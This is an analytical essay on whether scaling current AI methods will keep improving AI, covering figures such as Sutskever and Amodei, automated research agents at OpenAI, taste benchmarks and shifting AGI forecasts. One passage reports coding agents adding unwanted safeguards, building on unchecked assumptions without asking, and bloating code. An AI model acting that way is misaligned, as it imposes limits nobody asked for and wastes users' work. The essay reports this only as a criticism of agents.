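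A week before his interview appeared, Oriol Vinyals, one of the leaders of Google's Gemini project, wrote a post about the newly released Gemini 3. Kellogg (2025) reproduced the post in *Bluesky Thread*. Vinyals credited the model to better pretraining and post-training, "contra the popular belief that scaling is over". He said the improvement over Gemini 2.5 was as big as any the team had seen, with "no walls in sight", and called post-training "a total greenfield" with a lot of room for new algorithms. Kellogg took the post to mean that Gemini 3 was a much larger model, but Vinyals wrote only of "improving" pretraining, which could also mean better data or methods.

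Gemini 3 is good evidence that pretraining had not reached a limit by late 2025, and Raschka's analysis of OpenAI's base models suggests this was still true in 2026. This evidence counts less against Sutskever's argument, because he had told Patel that Gemini seemed to have found a way to get more out of pretraining, and he expected the data to run out "at some point".

### What another hundredfold would bring

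A hundredfold increase in scale is about one GPT generation, so Sutskever was doubting that one more step of that size would be enough for a transformation. He gave no measurement to support this. He did expect the increase to make a difference, so his claim depends on how large a difference counts as a transformation. His doubt is closer to a restatement of his conclusion than to a reason for it.

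Amodei holds almost the opposite view. In his February 2026 interview with Patel, he said he still believed what he had written in a 2017 document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". He had argued there that clever new methods don't matter very much and that only about seven things do: the amount of compute, the quantity of data, its quality and breadth, the length of training, an objective that can keep scaling, and two technical conditions that keep the numbers stable during training. He also said that Anthropic was seeing the same scaling in RL, on a wide variety of tasks, that it had seen in pretraining.

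Amodei's list leaves more room for new ideas than his summary of it does. Somebody had to think of rewarding a language model for correct answers before anyone could scale that objective, and the breadth of the data depends on what people think to include. Amodei also called it "a genuine puzzle" that models need trillions of words when people don't, though he guessed it probably didn't matter. He suggested pretraining is somewhere between human evolution and human learning. He said only that current methods may be enough, acknowledged that there might be gaps, and said Anthropic was also working on continual learning.

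Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, told the mathematician Hannah Fry that about half of his company's effort goes into scaling and half into innovation. "My betting is you're going to need both to get to AGI," he said, according to a transcript from Versolexis. In an interview at Davos in January 2026, he expected to need one or two more breakthroughs, according to Stellar Moments' summary, *Demis Hassabis* (2026). Later that year he told the investor Harry Stebbings that the returns to scaling were still very substantial, though a bit less than at the start, according to another Versolexis transcript. He thought that laboratories able to invent new algorithms would gain a growing advantage. He also said that Google's research groups had made about 90% of the breakthroughs behind the modern AI industry, so he would expect Google to have that advantage.

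Views among current and former OpenAI staff varied more. _AGI, ASI, A*I_ quotes Altman as saying that everything OpenAI sees today suggests "that it will happen". It also quotes a "Jerry", probably Jerry Tworek, who helped lead OpenAI's work on reasoning models. He was "pretty sure" that the transformer, the network design behind nearly all language models, would not be the last one. Schulman, who had left OpenAI by then, said only that "it's hard to know what we need".

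Sutskever and Hassabis both expect scaling to keep helping, and both think something essential is missing. They differ over how unusual the search for it is. Hassabis already has half of a large company looking for it, while Sutskever thinks most of the industry is doing something else. Amodei thinks nothing essential is missing, but he does not claim to be sure.

### More companies than ideas

Sutskever said that scaling "sucked out all the air in the room" and left the world with more companies than ideas "by quite a bit". Patel observed that language models from different companies are surprisingly similar. Sutskever attributed the similarity to pretraining, for which the companies all use much the same data, and said that differences begin to appear with RL.

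This explains why companies sell similar products, but they can do so while testing very different ideas in private. Outsiders can't count those ideas, and Sutskever keeps his own secret. Published ideas were not scarce. Just for learning on the job, researchers had proposed several kinds of self-distillation, memories that change at different speeds, and simulated practice. Ideas shown to work in a leading model are scarce, and showing that they work takes computing power as well as imagination.

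### Two GPUs and a promising idea

Sutskever argued that showing a new idea works does not take very many computers. He and his co-authors built AlexNet on two GPUs. The 2017 experiments that introduced the transformer each used between 8 and 64, which he guessed would equal about two of today's. He said the reasoning method behind o1 probably did not need an especially large amount of compute either. In the 1990s, by contrast, people with good ideas could build only very small demonstrations, which convinced nobody. He thought computers had since improved enough that a lack of computing power was no longer the main obstacle.

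Patel objected that the transformer did not become famous immediately, and that people adopted it because it kept working as they tried it with more and more compute. Sutskever agreed. Patel then asked how SSI, if it had 50 ideas, would know which was the next transformer and which would break down at a larger scale.

Some invented numbers show why this is difficult. Suppose that one idea in the 50 would work at full scale. A small experiment looks promising for that idea 80% of the time, and for each of the other 49 it looks promising 20% of the time. On average, the number of ideas that pass is

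$$0.8+49\times0.2=10.6.$$

Only about one in 13 of the ideas that pass a small test is the one that works, so the company has to test ten or eleven of them at a larger scale. If a large test costs 100 times as much as a small one, the large tests account for about 95% of the spending. There is also a 20% chance that the company has already discarded the right idea.

In Khatri and colleagues' experiments with RL, larger batches of problems and longer answers both slowed progress at first but later led to better results, so a researcher who judged by short runs would have rejected them. The whole study used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, enough to occupy 64 GPUs for over eight months.

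Sutskever's examples are also all ideas that succeeded. Many others must have looked good on a few GPUs, then failed and been forgotten. AlexNet is his best case, because two GPUs were enough to win the field's leading image-recognition contest. The transformer fits Patel's account better. Sutskever is right that an idea can start on a few machines, but a company choosing among many ideas still gains a lot from having more machines.

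He conceded that anyone who wants to build the very best system benefits from much more compute, and that compute becomes one of the main differences between companies when they all use the same approach. But he maintained that SSI's research was at less of a disadvantage than it looked, because much of the money his rivals raise is earmarked for serving customers.

### Reading beliefs from budgets

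Fortune (2026) reported in February that the largest cloud companies were committing hundreds of billions of dollars a year to capital spending. That was about a hundred times the $3 billion SSI had raised in total. If spending reflects what companies believe, the industry had rejected Sutskever's thesis.

But the comparison doesn't measure belief very well. A data centre can serve customers or test a new idea as easily as it can train a larger version of an old model, so a company might buy one even if it thought Sutskever was right. He told Patel that when one company shows that a different approach works, the others try to work out how. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel expected rivals to copy the first successful form of continual learning soon after its release. A company with enormous data centres could wait for someone else to have the idea, then copy it and scale it up.

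Low spending is just as hard to interpret. Patel told Amodei that a company expecting a "country of geniuses" within a few years ought to want the largest data centre it could get, yet Anthropic was buying less than some competitors. Amodei replied that Anthropic's revenue was running at about $10 billion a year at the start of 2026 and had been growing tenfold annually. At that pace it would reach $100 billion by the end of 2026 and $1 trillion by the end of 2027. Anthropic has to order computing capacity a year or two ahead, so he could commit now to buying $1 trillion of it a year. If revenue then came to only $800 billion, he said, nothing could save the company from bankruptcy. If revenue grew fivefold a year instead of tenfold, it would reach only $250 billion.

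He was confident about the technology but less sure how soon customers would pay for it. His caution is therefore weak evidence that he doubts scaling, and his competitors' spending is also weak evidence that they believe in it.

Investors who bet on new ideas don't need to be very confident either. If success would make SSI worth $1 trillion, about a 3% chance of it is enough to justify the company's $32 billion valuation, ignoring the years of waiting. Meta was spending heavily on scale, but it also offered to buy SSI, which was founded on the belief that scale wasn't enough. Sutton's Oak Lab is another bet on new ideas.

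### The automated Ilya

Someone could accept everything Sutskever says about missing ideas and still favour scaling RL as the way to find them. AI research consists largely of writing code and running experiments, the kinds of work at which RL improves models most. If scaled-up RL produced an AI system that could do research, a company could run many copies of it, and the copies could find out how to make models learn efficiently.

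People who expect rapid progress within five years told Patel that a million copies of "automated Ilya" could solve the problem. This reminded him of the old joke about a shop that loses money on every sale but makes it up in volume. He found it "super implausible" that an automated researcher could find the algorithm for general intelligence, which people have sought for most of a century, "while not having the basic learning capabilities that children have".

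The joke works only if the copies need the ability they are looking for. Engineers who can't fly have designed aircraft, and a system that learns slowly might design one that learns quickly. Patel's objection is stronger if research depends on learning on the job, as it does for a scientist who develops a feel for a problem over years. A model would then have to keep what it learned from thousands of experiments in its context or in notes.

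He also argued that laboratories don't act as if they believe the reply. Automating a researcher like Sutskever doesn't require a consultant's skill with PowerPoint, yet they were paying for models to be trained in skills of that kind. He inferred that they expect models to keep generalizing poorly. But such skills earn money in the meantime, and the spending is also consistent with Amodei's explanation that training on varied tasks helps models generalize.

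Sutskever raised a different doubt when Patel asked what a company would gain from copies of him. He said there would "definitely be diminishing returns", because a research group needs people who think differently. Models that share their pretraining data may be more alike than human colleagues. He suggested that competition could help, since an agent that sees others trying one approach has a reason to try another.

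Copies also have to share the computers on which they run experiments. And the work they can't do yet holds up the rest. If AI removes a fraction $r$ of the time a project takes, the project goes

$$\frac{1}{1-r}$$

times as fast. Amodei told Patel in February that coding models were speeding up Anthropic's work by perhaps 15 to 20% overall, compared with about 5% six months earlier. A 20% speed-up means that AI has removed one-sixth of the time. If it removed 80%, research would go five times as fast, and no amount of further improvement in the same tasks would raise that.

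Patel was sceptical even of Amodei's figure. He cited a study in which experienced programmers felt more productive with AI but were about 20% less productive. He also asked why, if the tools helped so much, the company with the best coding model didn't pull steadily ahead. Amodei replied that a 5% gain had been too small to notice. He said Anthropic saw the benefit in its model launches and was under too much commercial pressure to fool itself.

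### Agents inside OpenAI

Much better measurements came later in the year. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had met its goal of building an automated "research intern". OpenAI defined this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

By mid-August, the median member of its research organization was using more than $600 of agent computation a day at list prices, and the top tenth more than $7,000. Agents worked a combined 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. Until June, humans had worked more hours than agents. Fortune (2026) noted that a few people seemed comfortable running many agents, while most used them more sparingly.

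This does not mean that research went four times as fast. Experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but OpenAI noted that its available compute had also grown a lot. It expected the tasks hardest to automate to take up more of researchers' time and become the main bottleneck. In the preceding six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

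OpenAI also sorted the agents' output by type of work. Code was the largest category in January, and by August technical help and monitoring of training runs had grown noticeably. High-level planning remained a very small share of the output. People still set the priorities, judged which ideas to pursue and decided what to scale up.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), published in November, estimated that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without help in October, up from 23% in March. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) noted that results varied widely with the type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of tasks writing code for serving models. The heaviest users were spending up to $23,000 a day.

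Sutskever had told Patel that research has two bottlenecks, having ideas and being able to bring them to life. OpenAI's agents were easing the second very quickly. That makes his thesis look stronger in one respect, because ideas become relatively scarcer as testing them takes less work. But it also weakens his practical advice, because a laboratory that can test far more ideas doesn't have to be as good at choosing them, provided it has the computers to run the tests.

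### Two tests of research taste

Whether AI can also take over the choosing depends on what researchers call taste. Two benchmarks from the second half of 2026 were designed to measure it, and their results seem to conflict.

*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested how well a model designs experiments for a given problem. The benchmark has eight open-ended tasks typical of AI research at leading laboratories. The model being tested proposes an experiment, a separate coding agent carries it out and reports the result, and the model decides what to try next. Every model works with the same coding agent, so programming skill doesn't affect the comparison. A run ends after 40 hours of computation on an H100, a widely used AI chip, or 120 hours of elapsed time.

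Twenty-four human experts also did the tasks, at least two on each, and their best attempt at each task set the standard. A model that reaches that standard with half the experimental compute scores 2. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37, at about a thirtieth of the experts' average cost. The best models' scores had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

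The acceleration disappears when Sherburn measures the quality of the final results instead of the compute they took. By that measure, performance kept doubling about every 14.6 months. Both trends can be real, because progress on a task usually slows as a run goes on. Suppose each doubling of compute near the end of a run adds only two points to the result. A model that finishes two points ahead of the expert could have matched them with half the compute, so it scores 2. A model that finishes four points ahead could have done so with a quarter, so it scores 4. A steady rise in quality then appears as very rapid growth in efficiency. That efficiency is valuable to a laboratory short of chips, but it doesn't mean that the models' discoveries are improving at the same rate.

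In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested an earlier stage of research. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write proposals for AI safety projects and asked experienced researchers to score them. The researchers discussed their disagreements and could then revise their scores. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals for which the researchers were strongly confident about which was better, and estimated that another human expert would agree with the researchers' choice 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time.

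Someone tossing a coin would get 50%, and with only 92 pairs would do as well as Fable 5 about one time in 25.

| | TasteVal | TASTE |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the model does | Designs experiments on a given problem and adjusts after each result | Chooses between two proposals before anyone tries them |
| What counts as success | Reaching a measured result with less compute | Agreeing with experienced researchers |
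| Best model compared with people | 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempt | 60% agreement, against 77% |

Both results can be right because they concern different abilities. In TasteVal, a model that starts with a poor idea learns this from the experiment and can try another. In TASTE, it makes one judgement and gets no feedback. Models have improved fastest at work with a measurable result, which TasteVal provides and TASTE does not.

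The 60% is also harder to interpret than the 2.3. Baig and colleagues used human preferences because nothing better was available, and nobody carried out the proposals to see which led to better research. A model that disagreed with the experts might sometimes have been right. But the experts felt sure about these pairs, so a model with good judgement should have found many of them easy.

Neither benchmark tests the kind of taste that Sutskever says guides him. He described it as a sense of how AI ought to be, drawn from beauty, simplicity and the right inspiration from the brain. It gives him what he called a top-down belief, which sustains him when experiments contradict him. An experiment can fail because the idea is wrong or because the code has a bug, and the researcher has to decide whether to keep debugging. TasteVal does not test the choice of problem. TASTE tests something like it,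 but only for proposals that a model wrote.

How much this matters for the automated-researcher argument depends on what kind of idea is missing. Several of the critics' complaints are about things a program can measure, such as how many examples a model needs to learn a skill, or how much it forgets after learning another. If the solution is one of many possible changes to today's training methods, agents that are good at running measured experiments could find it without much taste in problems. But if it requires someone to see that the field has been measuring the wrong thing, as Sutton believes, better scores on TasteVal won't help much.

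The difficulty that Patel raised with Sutskever remains even when the goal is measurable. TasteVal allows 40 GPU-hours for a task, a ten-thousandth of what Khatri and colleagues used to study a single training recipe. An automated researcher that finds a promising method within that limit still has to show that the method works in a model that takes thousands of times more compute to train, and the computers needed for that test will also be needed to test every other promising idea.

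## How forecasters changed their estimates

The best-documented forecasts of AI milestones moved to later dates during 2025 and then to much earlier ones in 2026. Sutton, Karpathy and Sutskever gave their interviews near the end of the period when forecasts were moving later, but the forecasters' stated reasons don't indicate that the interviews contributed to the delay.

The AI Futures Project, a research group, has published the fullest record of how its estimates changed. Its April 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, describes AI automating programming, taking over AI research and becoming superintelligent, all during 2027.

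### Dates that slipped before the interviews

Eli Lifland, one of the scenario's writers, explained in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that its timeline was close to lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. A median forecast is the date by which the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. By the time they published, both men's medians were later than the scenario. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists their medians for AGI, which the group defines as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks:

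| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
| --- | --- | --- |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July (Lifland) or August (Kokotajlo) 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

More than half of the delay in each man's forecast came before Sutton's interview of 26 September. Kokotajlo's August estimate followed a conversation with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who was extrapolating measured progress on software tasks. Greenblatt calculated in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) that models were four years from doing month-long tasks with 80% reliability. In November, Kokotajlo said that things were going somewhat slower than in *AI 2027*. The record contains no separate reason for his small change in January.

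Lifland attributed his July change to corrections to the group's forecasting model and to evidence that AI tools had slowed some programmers down. His November change came from early results of a new model, which AI Futures Project introduced in December in *AI Futures Model* (2025). That paper put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the old model had, largely because it assumed that AI would speed up research less before that point.

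Neither man cited the interviews, but the interviews may still have had some influence, since forecasters don't record everything that affects them. Kokotajlo had written in February 2025 that "events like the pretraining slowdown" had probably shaped his intuitions, so he and the critics were partly reacting to the same news.

Press coverage made the delay look bigger than it was. The Guardian reported in a headline that a leading AI expert had delayed his timeline. According to the AI Futures Project, the Guardian and several other outlets had compared the year the group once thought most likely with a new figure of a different kind. In a forecast with a long tail of late dates, the most likely year comes well before the median, so comparing the two shows a delay even if the forecaster hasn't changed his mind.

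### METR's time horizon

Greenblatt's calculation used a measure from METR, the organisation that had found o3 succeeding half the time on tasks that take a person an hour and a half. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then has models attempt the same ones. It fits a curve to the results, which can be written as

$$P(\text{success})=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}},$$

where $t$ is the time a person needs and $\beta$ controls how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When $t=h$ the model succeeds half the time, and $h$ is its 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is shorter, at $h/4^{1/\beta}$. If $\beta$ were 1, a model with a 12-hour horizon at 50% would have a 3-hour horizon at 80%. The horizon measures how hard a task the model can do, not how long the model works on it.

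Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, puts the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, the leading model at the start of the year, at about five hours. Horizons had doubled a little less than twice a year since 2019, which implied just under 20 hours by the end of 2026. In January, Cotra forecast 24 hours, to allow for the faster recent trend continuing. Opus 4.6 then reached about 12 hours, two and a half months after Opus 4.5. Its 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 hours, barely above the figure for Opus 4.5, to 66 hours, because the model could do nearly all of METR's long tasks.

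Measuring at 80% reliability avoids some of this trouble because it depends on shorter tasks. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reports that the leading models reached three hours by that measure in April 2026.

METR extended its test on 20 November. The new version adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer, and some abilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) state in their title that *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and warn there that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

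### How a faster trend moved the dates in April

To forecast a milestone's date from horizons, a forecaster needs a starting horizon, a doubling time and a guess at the horizon the milestone requires. The AI Futures Project used this method to forecast what it calls an Automated Coder, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published in April 2026, Kokotajlo's median estimate for this milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030.

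The forecasters mostly cited measurements as their reasons for changing their estimates. METR had revised its method, and three new models, including Opus 4.6, had stayed on the fast trend that began in 2024. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, from three years of human work to one, but he based this change on his judgement of the "impressiveness of Opus 4.6".

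A simple extrapolation shows how much each change moves the date. Starting from three hours in April 2026, and counting a year as 2,000 working hours, a three-year horizon is 11 doublings away, which takes five years at 5.5 months per doubling. Cutting the doubling time to 4 months saves about 16 months, and lowering the required horizon to one year saves another six, which brings the date to mid-2029. The group's model gives an earlier date because it allows growth to speed up as AI helps with research.

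### What a longer horizon leaves open

Two reanalyses suggest that the trend in time horizons is more reliable than any single horizon estimate. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) accounted for uncertainty in the times people took on the tasks, including their failed attempts. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would multiply or divide the horizons by 2.3. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR timed stronger programmers on the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler couldn't test.

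Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that multiplying the time a task takes a person by a given factor doesn't always add the same amount of difficulty for AI. Tasks that take a person 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as those that take 30. Going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than going from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases. Growth at the short end of METR's chart probably overstated how much models had improved, which makes the later growth more impressive.

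The main problem with using time horizons to judge Sutskever's claim about generalization is that a laboratory could greatly lengthen a model's horizon by training it on enough checkable software tasks, without making it any better at learning an unfamiliar job. The horizon also doesn't measure how much training data the model needed or whether it gets better at a job over months of doing it.

In its November update, METR also began to test judgement. Models designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers, who considered none of them useful, and were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results make it risky to assume that a time horizon measured on software tasks applies to work in general.

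### From horizons to speed-ups

The AI Futures Project also had doubts about the measure, because nobody knew what horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two more methods, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers.

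The uplift method assumes that the speed-up above 1 doubles at a steady rate. If uplift is now $u_0$, an Automated Coder corresponds to $u_{AC}$, and the doubling time is $T$, the wait is

$$T\log_2\frac{u_{AC}-1}{u_0-1}.$$

Kokotajlo estimated present uplift at 2, the target at 20 and the doubling time at 5 months, which put the target 21 months away, in May 2028. The estimate of 2 relied partly on a survey in which Anthropic's employees estimated their own uplift at 4. An experiment by METR had found an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Starting from 1.04 would move the date to spring 2030.

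After weighing all three methods, Kokotajlo forecast that the Automated Coder would arrive in November 2027, Brendan Halstead in January 2029 and Lifland in January 2030. Lifland gave a 10% chance that it would come after October 2070. He also made an adjustment close to the critics' concerns. In the AI Futures Project's fuller account of the August forecasts, he noted that the model assumed data would improve in step with algorithms, and guessed that modelling data properly would lengthen timelines a bit, especially if synthetic data proved hard to rely on.

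Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) also compared events with the group's own scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. In February they found that measured progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and they later raised that figure to 75%.

### The November revision

Three months later, the forecasts moved sharply earlier. In August, Kokotajlo had given even odds that a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive before 2029. The term means an AI system so capable that a company would do better relying on it alone than employing the world's best human researchers without AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all expected it to arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

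Lifland and colleagues changed their estimates mainly because of a METR report on Anthropic. METR estimated that the company was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had historically, though it wouldn't have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI alone was multiplying the pace by about 1.7 (roughly $2^{0.8}$). In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

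They then extrapolated simple trends, which gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. They also ran their full model with many different settings and kept only the runs that matched METR's estimate. The median date from those runs was February 2027. This result is somewhat suspect because the model had assigned METR's estimate less than a 4% chance. The model itself may therefore be wrong, and selecting its most extreme runs would not fix it. They looked for reasons the model had failed but reached no strong conclusions.

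The November revision started from measured progress but added more guesswork than the April one. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reported that the acceleration appeared in benchmark scores, but that METR had no decisive evidence of its cause. Tadepalli, who had earlier endorsed METR's findings, thought in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026) that more computing power for experiments was a likely cause. If so, the acceleration would continue only as long as Anthropic kept adding computing power at the same rate.

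Tadepalli's other objection concerns what happens after AI can do AI research. METR's report gives no evidence on whether progress will then be held up by the need for data from other kinds of work, which is hard to collect. This is the same question about generalization that was disputed in late 2025.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed that dates should move earlier but put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He thought many people were only then taking in evidence that had been available for months. A forecast can therefore change suddenly because the forecaster has just noticed older evidence, as well as because something new has happened.

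### Patel changes his mind

Patel's own forecast moved about as sharply. Earlier in 2026 he would have said that superintelligence was "at least the better part of a decade" away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), published on 13 November, he expected AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly as early as 2027.

He cited METR's report and the speed of progress in mathematics, where AI had gone in three years from unreliable addition to solving a Millennium Prize problem. He argued that AI research resembles the part of mathematics where models excel. A laboratory mostly wants to know whether a change makes training work better, and it can find out by trying many combinations of known ideas, without a deep new theory.

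A year earlier, Patel had dismissed the idea that automated researchers could find the missing algorithm for learning. He now thinks they might, which is why he changed his estimated date. He hasn't withdrawn his complaint about today's models, though. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he repeated that they lack basic learning abilities, which makes them less productive, and rejected the idea that a system like GPT-6 could already automate all white-collar work.

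### An expert panel's forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute runs LEAP, a panel of AI scientists, economists, other specialists and superforecasters (people with strong records of predicting world events). For LEAP's *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines*, the institute repeated a question from summer 2025 about AI's effect on society by 2040. Panelists could come to expect a bigger or smaller effect without changing their date for AGI.

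The panel's forecasts for specific tests are easier to interpret. Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026. He was more optimistic than most of the panel, yet AI reached 94% by September. Most panelists also expected AI to reach an 80% time horizon of three hours by the end of 2026, but it did so eight months earlier. The panel made its FrontierMath forecasts before the interviews, so the critics can't have caused its caution on that test.

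### Time until what?

These dates refer to different events, and some are medians while others are probabilities of meeting a deadline:

| Event | Forecaster | Estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI replaces a company's programmers | Kokotajlo, Halstead and Lifland, August 2026 | Medians of November 2027, January 2029 and January 2030 |
| AI replaces the best AI researchers | Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Likely in 2027 |
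| AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks | Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | 35–65% before 2028 |
| AI surpasses every human expert | Ege Erdil, November 2026 | About 20% before 2029 |
| Full automation | Ege Erdil, November 2026 | Median of 2040 |

Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, discussed his estimates with Kokotajlo in Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026). Kokotajlo put the chance of AI surpassing every expert before 2029 at more than 50%. The two agreed that the difference between 20% and 50% mattered little for what governments should do. The dates 2027 and 2040 alone would make their disagreement look much larger.

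People can also expect the same test scores and still give very different dates. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* uses Lifland and Erdil as its example. Erdil has a longer timeline more because he doubts that benchmarks measure progress towards human-level AI than because he expects slow gains on them. Another year of rising time horizons should therefore move Lifland's date much more than Erdil's. Questions with similar names can also have different criteria. The AI Futures Project warns that a question about "human-machine intelligence parity" on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, might resolve before AI meets the group's own definition of AGI.

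Sutskever's range of 5 to 20 years was for a system that learns as well as a person, and none of the events in the table is quite the same. A Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 wouldn't contradict him, because it might do its job through enormous numbers of experiments, long contexts and skills trained in advance. AI that beat top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks that year would be much harder to reconcile with his range, because learning an unfamiliar job from a few weeks' experience is itself a cognitive task that people are good at.

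## Which predictions can be checked, and how they fared

The AI Futures Project attaches dates to defined events, so anyone can check its forecasts. The critics of late 2025 seldom did that. Much of what they said described the models of the time, and several of their forecasts had no deadline. But Karpathy cited the failings of 2025's agents as a reason to expect slow progress, so this section treats his remarks about them as predictions that the failings would last.

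| Prediction | What would count against it | Evidence by December 2026 | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Karpathy: agents need about ten years to work like employees | Agents doing whole jobs well before 2035 | Coding agents became useful within weeks but still need supervision | Too early |
| Karpathy: agents are bad at code that nobody has written before | Agents writing useful new code | Agents run experiments on his own unusual project and write new proofs | Failed |
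| Sutskever: current methods will "peter out" | Large gains continuing | Major results in mathematics and physics | Failed so far |
| Sutskever, three days later: improvement will continue | A stall | The same results | Held |
| Sutskever: something important will still be missing | General intelligence built with current methods | No agreement on what is missing | Untestable for now |
| Sutskever: AI companies may earn "stupendous revenue" without profits | Low revenue or large profits | $27 billion in one quarter for Anthropic and OpenAI, with operating losses at both | Held so far |
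| Ord: after another jump or two, more gains from RL will take impractically large increases | Several further jumps from affordable increases | Companies don't publish their RL compute | Untestable from outside |
| Patel: laboratories' revenue is four orders of magnitude too low | A smaller gap | About three orders at the time, about two and a half now | Failed |
| Patel: a laboratory will release something it calls continual learning in 2026 | No such release by 31 December | In August he was still describing models that keep notes | Too early |
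| Patel: models will earn hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030 | Revenue levelling off near its present rate | More than $100 billion a year at the current rate | Too early, but on course |

### Agents and unfamiliar code

When Karpathy spoke to Patel in October 2025, he had just published nanochat, about 8,000 lines of code that train a small chatbot from start to finish. He had tried coding agents on it and found them "not net useful". He had written his own code for the step in which eight GPUs combine their results during training, and the agents kept trying to replace it with the standard component most programmers use. They also added safeguards he didn't want and used outdated commands. He blamed their memory of how people usually write such code.

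Patel pointed out that this mattered for forecasts, because many people expect AI to speed up its own development by writing code for new kinds of models. Karpathy agreed that it was part of why his timelines were longer. He thought pretraining gives a model both knowledge and the ability to solve problems, and that the knowledge sometimes gets in the way. He wanted researchers to find ways to remove some of the knowledge and keep what he called the "cognitive core".

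The agents improved much sooner than he expected. On 24 November, 38 days after the interview appeared, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5. In *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months* (Willison, 2026), Simon Willison, a programmer who writes a well-known blog about language models, describes Opus 4.5 as the first of three turning points. Until then, he had to correct Claude Code so often that it didn't clearly save him time. With Opus 4.5 it usually got things right, and OpenAI's Codex became similarly reliable with that month's GPT-5.1 models.

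Karpathy went from 80% manual coding in November to 80% agent coding in December, according to The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"*. In late December he wrote that he had "never felt this much behind as a programmer", Business Today (2025) reports. On 26 February 2026, in a post that Willison reproduces, he said that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since".

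The Decoder's headline adds that he had called agents useless three months earlier. He did reverse what he had said about coding, but the headline overstates the change, because his October complaint was about agents as employees. In January they still fell some way short of his standard for an employee. He compared their mistakes to those of "a slightly sloppy, hasty junior dev", and complained that they built on wrong assumptions without checking them, didn't ask for clarification, and wrote 1,000 lines where 100 would do. A company might hire such a developer, but it would expect them to learn from correction. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025, but the agents' tendency to write too much is a reason for caution about such measures.

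His remark about code that nobody has written before looks worse in hindsight. By March 2026 he had built autoresearch, a system in which a coding agent runs hundreds of experiments, largely by itself, to find better ways of training nanochat, the same project that agents had kept misunderstanding five months earlier. Tobias Lütke, the head of the e-commerce company Shopify, used a variant of autoresearch on Liquid, web-page template software that hundreds of people had worked on over 20 years. After about 120 automated experiments, Liquid processed templates 53% faster.

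As Willison points out, Liquid came with 974 automatic tests, so the agent could immediately check whether a change had broken something. The agent also had a speed measurement to improve. This is probably the easiest kind of new code for agents to write, because they can try many versions and keep the ones that score better. Karpathy was wrong that novelty itself would hold agents back for long, but these examples don't show how well they handle unfamiliar code when nobody has written tests for it.

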